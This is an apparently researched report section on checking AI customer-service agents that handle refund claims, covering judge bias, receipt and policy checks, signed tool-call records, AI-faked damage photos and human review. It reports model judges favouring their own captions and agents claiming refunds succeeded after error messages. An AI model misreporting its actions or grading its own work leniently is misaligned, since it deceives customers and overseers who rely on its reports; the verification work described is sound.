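A model that checks its own draft may also be too generous. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 vision-language models write captions for 4,500 images and then score their own and one another's captions, producing 1.3 million scores. A model might rate its own captions highly because they are good, so the researchers checked whether it rated them higher than the other judges did, after adjusting for how generous each judge was in general.

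All 12 models favoured their own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own captions an average score of 0.80 out of 1, while GPT-4o gave the same captions 0.69. In one case, Gemini gave its own caption an unusually high score even though the caption contained a hallucination. Some models, particularly in the LLaVA family, also favoured captions from other models in their family, so a verifier from the same family as the model it checks may not be neutral.

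The main results are standardised scores, which show how unusual a judge's generosity is but not how many hallucinations it would let through. A small bias could look large if the other judges agreed closely. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) covers text, but its comparison of each model's scores with trusted reference judgements is closer to what a shop needs to know.

The 12 models are also old, and the bias may be weaker or stronger in current ones. Current models' work still needs a fair check. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for its own employees.

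Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining the scores of several judges. A panel may therefore be fairer than a single judge even if it is not much more accurate, but it won't necessarily remove a bias that all its members share. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that vision-language judges give too much credit to informative answers, and links this to their reliance on text over the image. Such a judge might score a detailed account of a crack that isn't there higher than a plain statement that the base is intact.

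Asking narrow questions should limit both biases. If the verifier receives only a crop of the receipt and the question "What is the date?", the draft can't influence its answer.

### Delay and cost

The software company Improvado lists both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If checking one claim takes 2,000 input tokens, most of them for the image, and 100 output tokens, each check costs 2.5 cents, and checking a conversation with 20 claims costs 50 cents.

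Checking five claims in one request would cost about 4.5 cents, or 18 cents for the whole conversation, because the model processes each image only once per reply. But a single misreading could then affect several verdicts. If the model reasoned at length before answering, using 1,000 extra output tokens per claim, the separate checks would cost $1.50 per conversation. All these sums are small next to a $6 handover, so false alarms are likely to cost a shop more than the checks.

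Delay may matter more to the customer. A system can check several claims at once, but it has to extract a claim before checking it and gather the evidence before correcting the draft. Woodpecker has five stages that run in order. If each took two seconds, the customer would wait ten seconds longer for every reply. REVERSE avoids the separate stages, but it triggered retries in 63% of the descriptions. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues call the added computation minimal, but REVERSE can make up to 50 attempts, so an occasional reply could be slow.

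A shop can save time and money by checking only the claims that affect what happens next. In the kettle case, the date on the receipt determines whether the customer gets $45, so it is worth checking with a crop, a text reader and perhaps a second model. The kettle's material hardly needs checking.

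## Checking answers and actions against records and rules

Even a perfect description of the customer's two photos wouldn't settle the kettle claim. The photos can't show whether the receipt belongs to this customer, whether the shop has already refunded the order, or whether the 30-day rule covers this product. That evidence is in the shop's order records, its written rules and the log of the agent's actions.

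Ordinary software can check much of this evidence without a second model's judgement. But the kettle refund needs several checks, and each one adds to the chance of an error. If each of five checks went right 98% of the time and their errors were independent, all five would go right in about 90% of cases.

### Did a readable photo arrive?

The upload system records whether a file arrived, so the model shouldn't have to infer this from the customer's message. Before the model replies, software can count the files, try to open each one, and ask for a new photo if an image is too small or blurred to read.

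The model should then receive the number of files that opened, not the number the customer tried to send, because a false attachment count makes mirages more likely.

A similar risk arises in *MindFlow*, a customer-service agent for online shops (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It replaces long image addresses with short placeholders such as "[Image 1]" and retrieves the picture only when a tool needs it. This cut the average time for tasks with images from 11.59 to 5.93 seconds. But a placeholder also implies that a picture exists, so the software should remove the placeholder if the picture fails to load.

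A sharp photo of a toaster would pass all these checks. Only a model that looks at the content can reject it, and models do this much better when they have to classify the picture before answering.

### Does the receipt match an order?

A text reader or vision model extracts the order number, date, product and price from the receipt. Software then looks up the order and compares the fields. If the order is on file, the agent can use the recorded purchase date, so misreading an 8 as a 3 in the receipt's date no longer determines the outcome of the claim.

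A strict comparison rejects some valid receipts. "8/11" means 8 November in London and 11 August in New York. A total of $62 may cover the kettle and a $17 mug. Someone who received the kettle as a gift will have a receipt from another person's order. A mismatch should therefore lead to rereading the receipt or asking the customer, rather than a refusal.

A loose comparison is risky too, because one misread digit in the order number could bring up a stranger's order. The product and the customer's account should therefore also match. Even a full match shows only that the customer bought this kind of kettle. Linking the cracked kettle to that order would take a serial number.

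An agent can also read a value correctly and then pass on a different one. In *Beyond IVR*, a study of customer-support agents, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) found that agents sometimes copied the example value from a tool's description instead of using the customer's value. In their illustration, a credit score of 720 becomes 700. A shop can reduce this risk by having software copy the extracted order number straight into the tool, so the model never retypes it.

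### Does a written rule cover the claim?

Many agents find the relevant rule by retrieval. Software splits the policy pages into passages and turns each passage into a vector. It then gives the model the passages whose vectors are closest to the vector of the customer's question.

The closest passage may be out of date, or it may contain the general rule while an exception for clearance items is on another page. The model can also add a condition that no passage contains, such as requiring the original box, and the company may be liable for what the model invents.

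Comparing the draft with the retrieved text catches only some of these errors. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Basu (2026) tested a version of this check that measured how close each claim was in meaning to the agent's tool results. It caught 52% of planted errors and wrongly flagged 18% of sound replies, often because a correct claim was worded differently from the tool results. Measuring similarity probably also works badly for numbers, since "refunds within 30 days" and "refunds within 60 days" differ only in the number.

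The alternative is to write the rule as code:

refund allowed = broken, and (date it broke − date of purchase) ≤ 30 days, and not already refunded

The kettle passes, because the customer wrote on day 27 and it had already cracked. The code gives the same answer every time, and staff can read and change it.

But code can also repeat a mistake every time it runs. The shop's rule depends on when the product broke, and a programmer could easily use the date of the customer's message instead. The code would then wrongly refuse a customer who wrote on day 33 about a kettle that broke on day 29. Running the code on old claims that staff have already decided should expose this kind of mistake, if some of those claims came in late.

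Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, argue that once a company has good tests of what its agent should do, simpler and more readable programs can often replace the language model for the core logic. They don't test this claim. Replacing the model suits a 30-day limit better than a rule about "normal wear", which a person or a model still has to interpret.

### Does the agent follow the steps?

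An agent may be given every rule and still skip a required step. Balaji and colleagues, whose company runs such agents for call centres, tested for this in 703 simulated text conversations about online shopping, loans and telecommunications. Each conversation required a specific sequence of tool calls. The agent scored zero if it left out a call, added one or changed the order. Otherwise, its score was the share of tool inputs it got right.

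One of the two designs compared put the whole procedure and all the tools into a single prompt. In the other, software gave the model one step at a time, with only the tools for that step, and coded conditions determined the next step. The table shows the average scores for the single prompt, then for step-by-step control.

| Model | Everything works | A tool fails | The customer leaves out information |
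|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 |

Step-by-step control improved the two GPT models' results in conversations where something went wrong, but made no difference when everything worked. With the single prompt, agents often carried on after a failed call or without information they needed. Step-by-step control made them more likely to stop. A shop that tested only conversations without problems would therefore see little reason to adopt step-by-step control.

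Across all the conversations, GPT-4o-mini with step-by-step control scored 0.649, while the stronger GPT-4o with the single prompt scored 0.564. But when information was missing, as is common in real complaints, even GPT-4o with step-by-step control scored only 0.530.

All four models are old, and current ones may need less help. The experiment also can't show which part of the design helped, because the shorter prompt, the smaller set of tools and the coded conditions were all introduced together. The scoring is harsh because it penalizes a harmless second look at an order as much as a skipped identity check.

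### Is the amount within the agent's authority?

A limit built into the refund tool applies even if the model fails to follow an instruction such as "never refund more than $50". The tool can accept just an order number, take the price from the order record, and reject any amount above the limit. Step-by-step control also withholds the refund tool until the earlier checks have passed.

If a refund limit applies to each call separately, an agent that retries after a slow response could refund the same $45 twice. The tool should therefore cap the total refunded for each order and detect repeated requests.

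Customers may also learn which claims nobody examines. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 29 merchants and platform workers. One platform worker said the platform approved almost all appeals for up to 20 yuan without a return and accepted the loss. A second limit, on each customer's total refunds over several months, would reveal a long run of small claims.

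These limits cap the cost of a wrong refund but do nothing about wrong refusals. A $50 limit also allows a $45 refund that the shop doesn't owe.

### Did the refund go through?

Agents often finish without checking their work, as *TOBench* found, and some report success after receiving an error message. Basu proposes to catch false reports of this kind with signed records of every tool call, or "receipts". For the kettle refund, the process would work like this:

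1. The model requests a refund, and separate software sends the request to the payment system.
2. That software records the tool's name, the time, key facts such as the amount and status, and a hash of the input and of the output. A hash is a short code that changes if the data changes.
3. It signs the record with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge a record of a call that didn't happen.
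4. The model drafts its reply and labels each claim with its source, such as a tool's result or its own inference.
5. The software looks up the record behind each claim and compares the two.

The statement "I have refunded $45 to your card" would fail this check if there were no record of a refund, if the record showed a different amount, or if the status was "declined".

Basu tested the method on 1,800 artificial replies, 1,200 of which contained a planted error. The method reportedly caught 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the error-free replies, with a delay of about 12 milliseconds. The 91% may be slightly too high, because the six kinds of error were equally common and the paper's detection rates for them average 87%.

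| Planted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when there were results | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference stated as a result | 82.3% |
| A web source the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Natural errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. The labels are also a weak point, because open models supplied them only about 85% of the time and Claude about 92%. The software treats a reply without labels as unsupported. Without labels, it can still check some claims, such as counts, against the records, but it is less able to distinguish inferences from results.

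A receipt shows what the tool returned, which may be wrong. Of the claims that the system rated "fully verified", 98.7% were correct, and most of the rest repeated errors in the tool's data. A receipt can also go out of date. If the payment system returns "accepted" and the bank rejects the transfer an hour later, the record is genuine but the customer hasn't received the refund. Until the payment system confirms the transfer, the agent should write "I have requested your refund".

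A shop that runs its own software could get most of the benefit from an ordinary log that the model can't edit. The signature is more useful in a later dispute over whether someone changed the log. In the published version, the signature covers the hash of the tool's output but not the separate list of key facts, so the shop would also need to keep the full output.

### Should the vision model plan or only answer questions?

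These checks need specific facts from the photo, such as a date or whether the base is intact. In one design, a vision model supplies only those facts, and a separate planner decides what to do. Maio and Bollinger recommend a version in which the company's rules determine the decision. In MindFlow, the planner is a language model that proposes several plans, scores them and carries out the best. When it needs information from a picture, it sends the vision model a narrow request.

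Gong and colleagues argue that a vision model asked for a complete reply is more likely to ramble or hallucinate, and that developers can find errors more easily when they can read the description the model passes to the planner. Both points are plausible, but this approach depends on the planner asking the right question. One of their sample requests, "Describe the damage shown in the image", assumes there is damage. Models do badly on questions that assume something is present when it isn't, so "Is the kettle damaged?" would be safer.

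#### What MindFlow improved

They tested MindFlow in a shop for household essentials by randomly assigning customers to it or to an older system with prewritten answers. They measured the share of useful messages:

useful share = AI messages that staff judged appropriate / all messages from the AI and staff

| Type of question | Older system | MindFlow | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 31.39% | 89.82% | 186.14% |
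| Orders and delivery | 64.56% | 65.15% | 0.91% |

The paper's main reported result is an average improvement of 93.53%, the mean of the two relative gains. This average obscures how MindFlow did almost no better on orders. Averaging the shares before comparing the averages gives a gain of 62%.

The rows differ because the older system's product answers were incomplete and often out of date, whereas MindFlow could look up current information. The older system's fixed answers already worked fairly well for order status and shop policies. Refund questions are probably closer to the second row, though the test covered neither refunds nor damage claims.

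The measure also provides little evidence about hallucination. Staff judged whether a message was appropriate and relevant, and a false "I have refunded you" could seem both to someone who hadn't checked the payment log.

#### Tool against planner

Gong and colleagues also compared the two roles on the 53 tasks of *ECom-Bench*. Compared with using the vision model as the planner, using it as a tool raised the success rate on a single attempt by 108% with Doubao models and by 200% with Qwen models. Neither Qwen version completed any task in all five of five attempts.

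These gains are large, but the division of labour may not have caused them. A text-only model did the planning in the tool version, while a vision-language model did it in the planner version. The text-only models may have been better at planning and using tools. *ECom-Bench*'s own comparison has the same flaw.

A fairer test would use the same vision-language model as the planner throughout and change only whether it received the photo or a description of it. Reporting results separately for the 35 tasks without images would also help, because any difference on those tasks must come from something other than how the agent handled images.

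The main argument for the tool design is therefore that it is easy to inspect. If the shop can see that the vision model returned "3 November", that the planner applied the 30-day rule, and that the order record shows 8 November, it knows which part to fix.

### When the photo is false

Suppose the kettle is intact and the customer has used an image generator to add the crack to the photo. The photo arrives and is sharp, the receipt matches a real order, the rule covers broken kettles, and $45 is within the limit. A verifier that compares the reply with the picture will also approve the reply, because the picture does show a crack. The refund then goes through, even though the shop doesn't owe it.

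According to 肖 (2026), in *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？*, a report for the Chinese newspaper Workers' Daily, a court in Hunan convicted a man of fraud for faking photos of rotten durians and other expensive fruit to claim refunds. He obtained more than 100 refunds worth over 16,000 yuan, kept the fruit and resold it. The refunds averaged at most about 160 yuan each, so a limit on the size of single refunds might well have allowed them.

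In another case, a clothing seller noticed that the cuts in a supposedly ruined garment were too regular and that its bow had disappeared. When she pointed this out, the buyer withdrew the claim but filed it again the next day. The platform paid the claim even though the seller had refused it.

Customers in other countries have made such claims too. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* (2026) describes a customer of Boll & Branch, an American bedding company, who sent photos of torn sheets. One photo still had an AI watermark. Bogg, which makes tote bags, received the same photo twice, the second time with a rip added. The OECD's *AI-Generated Images Enable Sophisticated Refund Fraud on Vinted and E-Commerce Platforms* lists similar claims on Vinted, Amazon and Fnac. According to Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams*, fraudsters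 also forge receipts and other records that a shop might use to check a claim.

Nobody seems to know how common AI-generated damage claims are. Forter, which sells fraud prevention, calls them the fastest-growing form of return abuse, but Bogg sees only a couple a month. Shops also can't count the fakes they don't notice. Broader fraud figures don't help much, because they include old methods such as returning an empty box, and they also disagree. Practical Ecommerce's *AI Makes Refund Evidence Easier to Fake* puts fraudulent returns in the United States at about 9% of the 2025 total, while Modern Retail gives about 14%, though both credit the same two organisations.

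#### Evidence the customer doesn't control

The best check compares the customer's claim with something the customer can't edit. One durian seller had filmed the fruit as he packed it, and it didn't match the mouldy one in the buyer's photo. He then spent over 5,000 yuan contesting the $28 claim, including the cost of two 1,600-kilometre round trips, and police concluded that the buyer had fabricated the images (City News Service's *Seller Drives 1,600km Over US$28 Dispute, Sparking 'Refund-Only' Abuse Debate*). But packing footage can't disprove a claim that a crack appeared three weeks after delivery.

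Some of the workers Zhang and colleagues interviewed rely on codes attached to the product that a merchant can scan to confirm its identity. Others search for earlier copies of the photo submitted with a claim. One merchant found the same faked image in claims against four shops. This search fails if the fraudster generates a new image for every claim.

Image files can also contain data about the camera and the time of the photo. But a lawyer quoted by 肖 points out that platforms often compress uploaded pictures, which can destroy this data. A shop could keep the original file. Even then, missing data proves little, because ordinary apps remove it too.

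#### More pictures, or the product itself

Asking for photos from several angles makes forgery harder, because image generators still often fail to keep the same crack consistent from every side. Debevoise & Plimpton's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026) also suggests including an object of known size. A recorded video is stronger evidence than a photo, but it can also be faked. China Daily reported that police in Guangzhou detained a buyer who had made a synthetic video of dead crabs to get a refund.

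On a live video call, the shop chooses what the customer must film, so faked evidence is harder to prepare in advance. Boll & Branch asked for a call in the case of the torn sheets, and the customer never replied. That doesn't prove fraud, since some honest customers also refuse video calls.

Bogg doesn't always require customers to send back faulty bags, but it does when the damage looks suspicious. A return is about the strongest check available. But for a $45 kettle, postage and inspection could cost a large fraction of what the kettle sold for, and the customer has to wait.

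#### Detectors

Software can also look for signs of editing. Taobao and Tmall, two large Chinese shopping sites, have launched a model that does this for refund disputes, according to the OECD's *Taobao and Tmall Deploy AI to Combat Fraudulent Refunds with Fake Images*, which gives no error rates. Workers in the interviews check warnings from such tools by hand before contacting the customer, because the tools are unreliable.

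Even a good detector would mostly flag honest people if fakes are rare. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 damage claims use a doctored photo, and that a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of genuine photos. It would flag 90 fakes and 495 genuine photos, so 85% of the flagged customers would be honest.

### What the extra checks cost honest customers

A manager at Bogg told Modern Retail that the worst effect of AI fraud is the extra steps it creates for customers with honest claims. Debevoise & Plimpton similarly warn insurers against slowing or wrongly denying legitimate claims. In April 2026 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission asked for information about fraud in product recalls, including AI-generated submissions. Foley & Lardner's *When Recalls Go Rogue* notes that such fraud makes it harder for people with genuine claims to get a remedy.

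This cost can quickly exceed the savings. In the detector example, suppose that every fraudster gives up when the shop asks for a video, but so do 10% of honest customers.

| Who has to send a video | False claims stopped | Honest customers who give up |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 990 |
| Only customers with a flagged photo | 90 | About 50 |

If every claim is for $45, asking everyone saves the shop $4,500 in false refunds but costs honest customers $44,550 in refunds they were owed. Asking only the flagged customers saves the shop $4,050 and costs honest customers about $2,200. The 10% is invented and may be too low, since a merchant told Zhang and colleagues that most customers decline to film themselves opening the parcel.

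Using customers' past refunds to decide whom to ask also has problems. A new customer has no history, and someone who has received three faulty products has much the same refund record as someone who has invented three faults. One platform worker admitted that colleagues can give too much weight to an account's history and too little to the current case.

A flag from a detector or a customer's history justifies asking for another photo, but not accusing the customer. If the agent wrote "your photo is fake" to everyone the detector flagged, most recipients would be honest, and the statement would itself be a hallucination.

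## Staff and customers as checkers

Cases with a low confidence score, a mismatched receipt or a suspicious photo usually go to a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which depended mainly on people to evaluate their work.

### Four places to put a person

Staff can approve every draft, take over only the uncertain cases, or audit a sample of finished conversations. The shop can also leave customers to notice mistakes. The costs in this table are invented. They are based on staff time at 50 cents a minute, with 2.5 minutes to check a draft and 12 minutes to handle or audit a whole case, which gives the $6 handover cost used earlier.

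| Arrangement | What it can catch | What it tends to miss | Staff cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff approve every draft | Any error that the photo, records or rules reveal, before it does harm | Small errors in fluent drafts | $1,250 |
| Staff receive the least certain 15% | Errors that the system has doubts about | Confident errors | $900 |
| Staff audit 5% afterwards | Errors of any kind, but too late to prevent them | Everything outside the sample | $300 |
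| The customer judges | Errors about things the customer knows, such as which part broke | Errors about the shop's rules and records | $0 |

The second arrangement depends on how well the system identifies doubtful cases. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. A shop that chose between the two on accuracy alone could end up with about a third more review work.

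### Do reviewers correct the drafts?

Approval only works if the reviewer notices what is wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives reason to doubt that reviewers will. Twenty-seven radiologists viewed 50 mammograms and rated each one alongside a suggestion they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

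Part of that gap may come from correct suggestions raising the scores. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice also pushed accuracy below the unaided baseline.

Studies of people editing AI drafts have found similar but less dramatic results. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 novices wrote descriptions of videos for blind audiences, both from scratch and from AI drafts. Better drafts saved time, but the drafts' wording influenced the edits, and some subtle errors remained even though the novices could watch the video.

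In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers themselves, edited AI drafts of others directly, and told the model what to change in the rest. The last method took less effort but introduced new errors, so a shop that lets its staff ask a model to rewrite drafts should have them check the rewritten drafts as well.

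Staff filter out some bad drafts. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker on 1,570 drafted replies to patients. Staff had used 132 of them. The checker found 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. A few types of omission, such as failing to tell the patient to seek urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts, but the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts out of 132. Omissions are probably harder to notice because no sentence in the draft is wrong.

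The best evidence for review is a randomised trial, *A large language model for complex cardiology care*. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5% of the AI's responses. They identified most of the hallucinations, and their assessments with the AI contained fewer errors overall. However, the trial involved doctors working on complex cases, so its results may not apply to staff working through a queue of refund requests.

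A shop can test its reviewers by planting errors in some drafts. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well they do, because someone who approves everything will be right about every sound draft. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people were generally worse at judging AI work with planted errors than work without any.

Having staff approve AI drafts may not save much time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots edited nearly all the AI drafts they used and did not consistently save time. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports that drafts often created more editing work than they saved in a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 patient conversations. A shop might save more time because replies about refunds are shorter and more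 standard.

### Time, confidence and evidence

How long should a reviewer spend on a draft? Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. If a draft contains an error and finding it takes κ minutes on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is:

1 − e^(−V/κ)

Let q be the share of drafts with an error, c the cost of a missed error and R the cost of repairing one, both in minutes of staff time. The checking time that minimises the total cost is:

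V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worth the time. If q is above q†, a reviewer who knows the true error rate lets errors through at the rate q†, however good the agent is. A better agent therefore makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors that reach customers until q falls below q†.

For the kettle shop, a wrong answer costs $120, or 240 minutes of staff time. If an error takes one minute on average to find and two to repair, q† is 0.42%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the reviewer should spend about 2.5 minutes on each, and 0.42% will go out wrong. If the reviewer mistakenly believes that only 0.5% contain an error, they will spend ten seconds on each, and 4.2% will go out wrong.

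Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer rather than people. When told that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of what it really was, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, up from none.

Customer-service staff seem to decide within seconds whether to accept an AI suggestion. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, the best-performing workers took 6.4 seconds on average and the weakest took 7.7, which is hardly enough time to open an order record. Both groups were only slightly less likely to accept suggestions that the study classed as inconsistent, a sign of possible error. The best workers accepted 19.7% of consistent suggestions and 15.5% of inconsistent ones, while the weakest accepted 40.4% and 37.0%.

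A heavy workload probably makes this worse. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they put finishing ahead of understanding when short of time, and sometimes checked only whether the output looked plausible. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) adds that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so an accurate agent can be harder to review than a poor one. Neither source measures how many more errors a tired reviewer misses in customers' photos.

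Showing staff the model's confidence can also mislead them. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), four models judged whether images were real or synthetic, and all four were less accurate when they reported more confidence. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but 29% at level 7, the top of the scale. Staff who saw a 7 beside a fraud warning might well accuse an honest customer. The scores did contain useful information. When the researchers combined each verdict with its confidence, three of the four models were better than people at ranking synthetic images above real ones. A shop would have to recalibrate such scores on its own cases before showing them to anyone.

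Showing checkers the evidence is more promising, but adding text doesn't necessarily give them more evidence. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when they reviewed a long list of an agent's steps. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a large preregistered experiment on how explanations and sources affect people's reliance on a model's answers. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources reduced reliance on the wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make answers easier to check, whereas an explanation may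 only make an answer feel complete. The kettle shop's reviewer would therefore do better with an enlarged crop of the receipt beside "3 November" than with a paragraph explaining why the 30 days are over.

### What happens after a handover

The largest test of handovers in customer service also comes from Alibaba. In an August 2024 experiment, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, 2026) randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard chats, while 345 others handled all their chats themselves. The table compares 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people handled from start to finish.

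| How the chat reached a person | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contact within 7 days | Customer rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
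| It didn't | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Workers recovered the chats that had failed for technical reasons, though this took some extra time. They did much worse with frustrated customers, to whom they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang, Zhu and colleagues think the main reason is that the software detected frustration only late in the chat. That is plausible, but the frustrated customers may also have had harder problems, which the matching would not fully correct for. The pay scheme may also have contributed, because workers were paid for these chats by the number they completed, without the quality bonus they earned on other chats.

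In the chats that never reached a person, customers gave lower ratings but were no more likely to write again within a week. Neither measure shows whether the answer was right. Customers rated only 17% of all chats, and someone who believes a false answer may not write again.

### Be My AI at Microsoft

Customers who can't see an image are the least able to judge an answer about it. Be My Eyes (2023), a company that connects blind people with sighted helpers, announced in November 2023 that Microsoft's Disability Answer Desk had begun using Be My AI, its tool built on GPT-4. Blind and low-vision customers could send the tool images and get help with anything from installing Windows to reading a diagram, and could still ask for a human agent.

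The company reported that Be My AI resolved 90% of cases, taking 4 minutes on average, compared with 12 for a live agent. Interactions at the desk averaged 4.85 out of 5 stars.

But "resolved" meant that the customer had not chosen to go on to a human agent. Customers might make that choice because the answer was right, because they believed a wrong answer, because they gave up, or because they planned to ask a relative. A hallucination that convinced the customer would therefore count as a success. If 700 of 1,000 customers got the right answer, 120 believed a wrong one and 80 gave up, the resolution rate would still be 90%.

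The other 10% isn't an error rate either, since some people ask to talk to a person after a correct answer. The announcement doesn't report how many answers were right.

The time saving is more believable, although the human agents probably received the harder cases. At Alibaba, chats that were not handed over to a human were also about two-thirds shorter than comparable chats with human agents. Repeat contacts were no more common, which is some evidence that most of these chats went well. However, the chats involved standard requests, and few of the customers were likely to be blind.

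High user satisfaction doesn't establish that an app's answers are correct. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks as they used an app built on GPT-4o. The app's first descriptions averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. But it answered 22.2% of follow-up requests incorrectly and declined another 10.8%.

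Hallucinations appeared in 34.6% of the replies to questions about text or graphics. Many were hard to notice, such as a wrong address or a medicine dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. Participants nevertheless rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Current models should make fewer of these mistakes, but a customer still can't tell from hearing a reply whether the dose is right.

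### Checking without sight

Blind people have developed many ways to catch errors in apps that describe objects and read text aloud. *Misfitting With AI* (Alharbi, Lor and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 26 blind users of these apps. One participant's app described a packet as a possible ice pop, but the packet felt like corn on the cob. Another heard web addresses end in "dot corn" and knew that the app had misread "dot com". Participants also compared several apps, and asked sighted friends or relatives when the matter was important.

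These methods fail when the error is plausible and users can't check it by touch or hearing. One participant's app read "10/01" on a work form as October 1st, but the date was 10 January. Comparing apps can reveal a conflict without resolving it, as when one participant got both "clock" and "hat" for the same object.

For the kettle complaint, the possible checks might look like this:

| Claim | Check without sight | Where the check fails |
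|---|---|---|
| The product is a kettle | Its shape and weight | Two models with the same shape |
| It has a crack at the rim | Touch, or a leak | A hairline crack, or glass that is unsafe to touch |
| The receipt is dated 3 November | An order email, read aloud by a screen reader | A purchase with only a paper receipt |
| The warning light is red | Another app or a sighted person | Apps that make the same mistake, or nobody nearby |

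In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) asked 12 blind people to identify 15 grocery products with an app and say when it was wrong. The participants caught only about half of the errors, even though they were holding the products. On a second attempt they decided faster, but the share of errors they caught did not change significantly.

A human helper can guide a user through a task as well as give a second opinion. For *Emerging Practices for Large Multimodal Model (LMM) Assistance*, Xie, Yu and colleagues (2024) interviewed 14 Be My AI users, several of whom found that it described thermostats poorly. One of them called a volunteer, who watched by video while she turned the dial and told her when it reached 71 degrees.

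Newer work automates the habit of comparing apps. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) had three models describe each image three times and summarised where the nine descriptions disagreed. With these summaries, the 15 blind and low-vision participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims as they did with a single description. The method still can't reveal an error that all the models share.

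People interviewed by Alharbi and colleagues also wanted to challenge a result directly. A service desk could offer a button that sends the saved photo and the answer to staff, so customers can ask for a check without knowing what is wrong.

### Do warnings change what customers do?

A customer can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. Blanchard and colleagues therefore separate skepticism, verification and reliance. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. In one experiment, medical students took ChatGPT's diagnostic advice about as often with the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" as without it. In another, a measure that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims.

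However, *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) cites research in which warnings helped people detect hallucinations more often. It also describes a university chatbot that displayed its warning only on the login page, so users could easily have forgotten it by the time they read an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) cautions that even a permanent notice may lose its effect over time.

Specific warnings seem to work better, though few studies have tested them and hardly any involved a company's own chatbot. In an experiment described by Blanchard and colleagues, people found more errors across three kinds of task after reading where the AI tended to fail. In the kettle example, a warning such as "I can't tell whether the date is the 3rd or the 8th" gives a sighted customer something to check. A blind customer also needs another way to check, such as an offer to look up the order or pass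 the photo to staff.

The blind people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether they wanted confidence ratings. Some would have used them to discard poor results quickly, while others didn't want more information to listen to.

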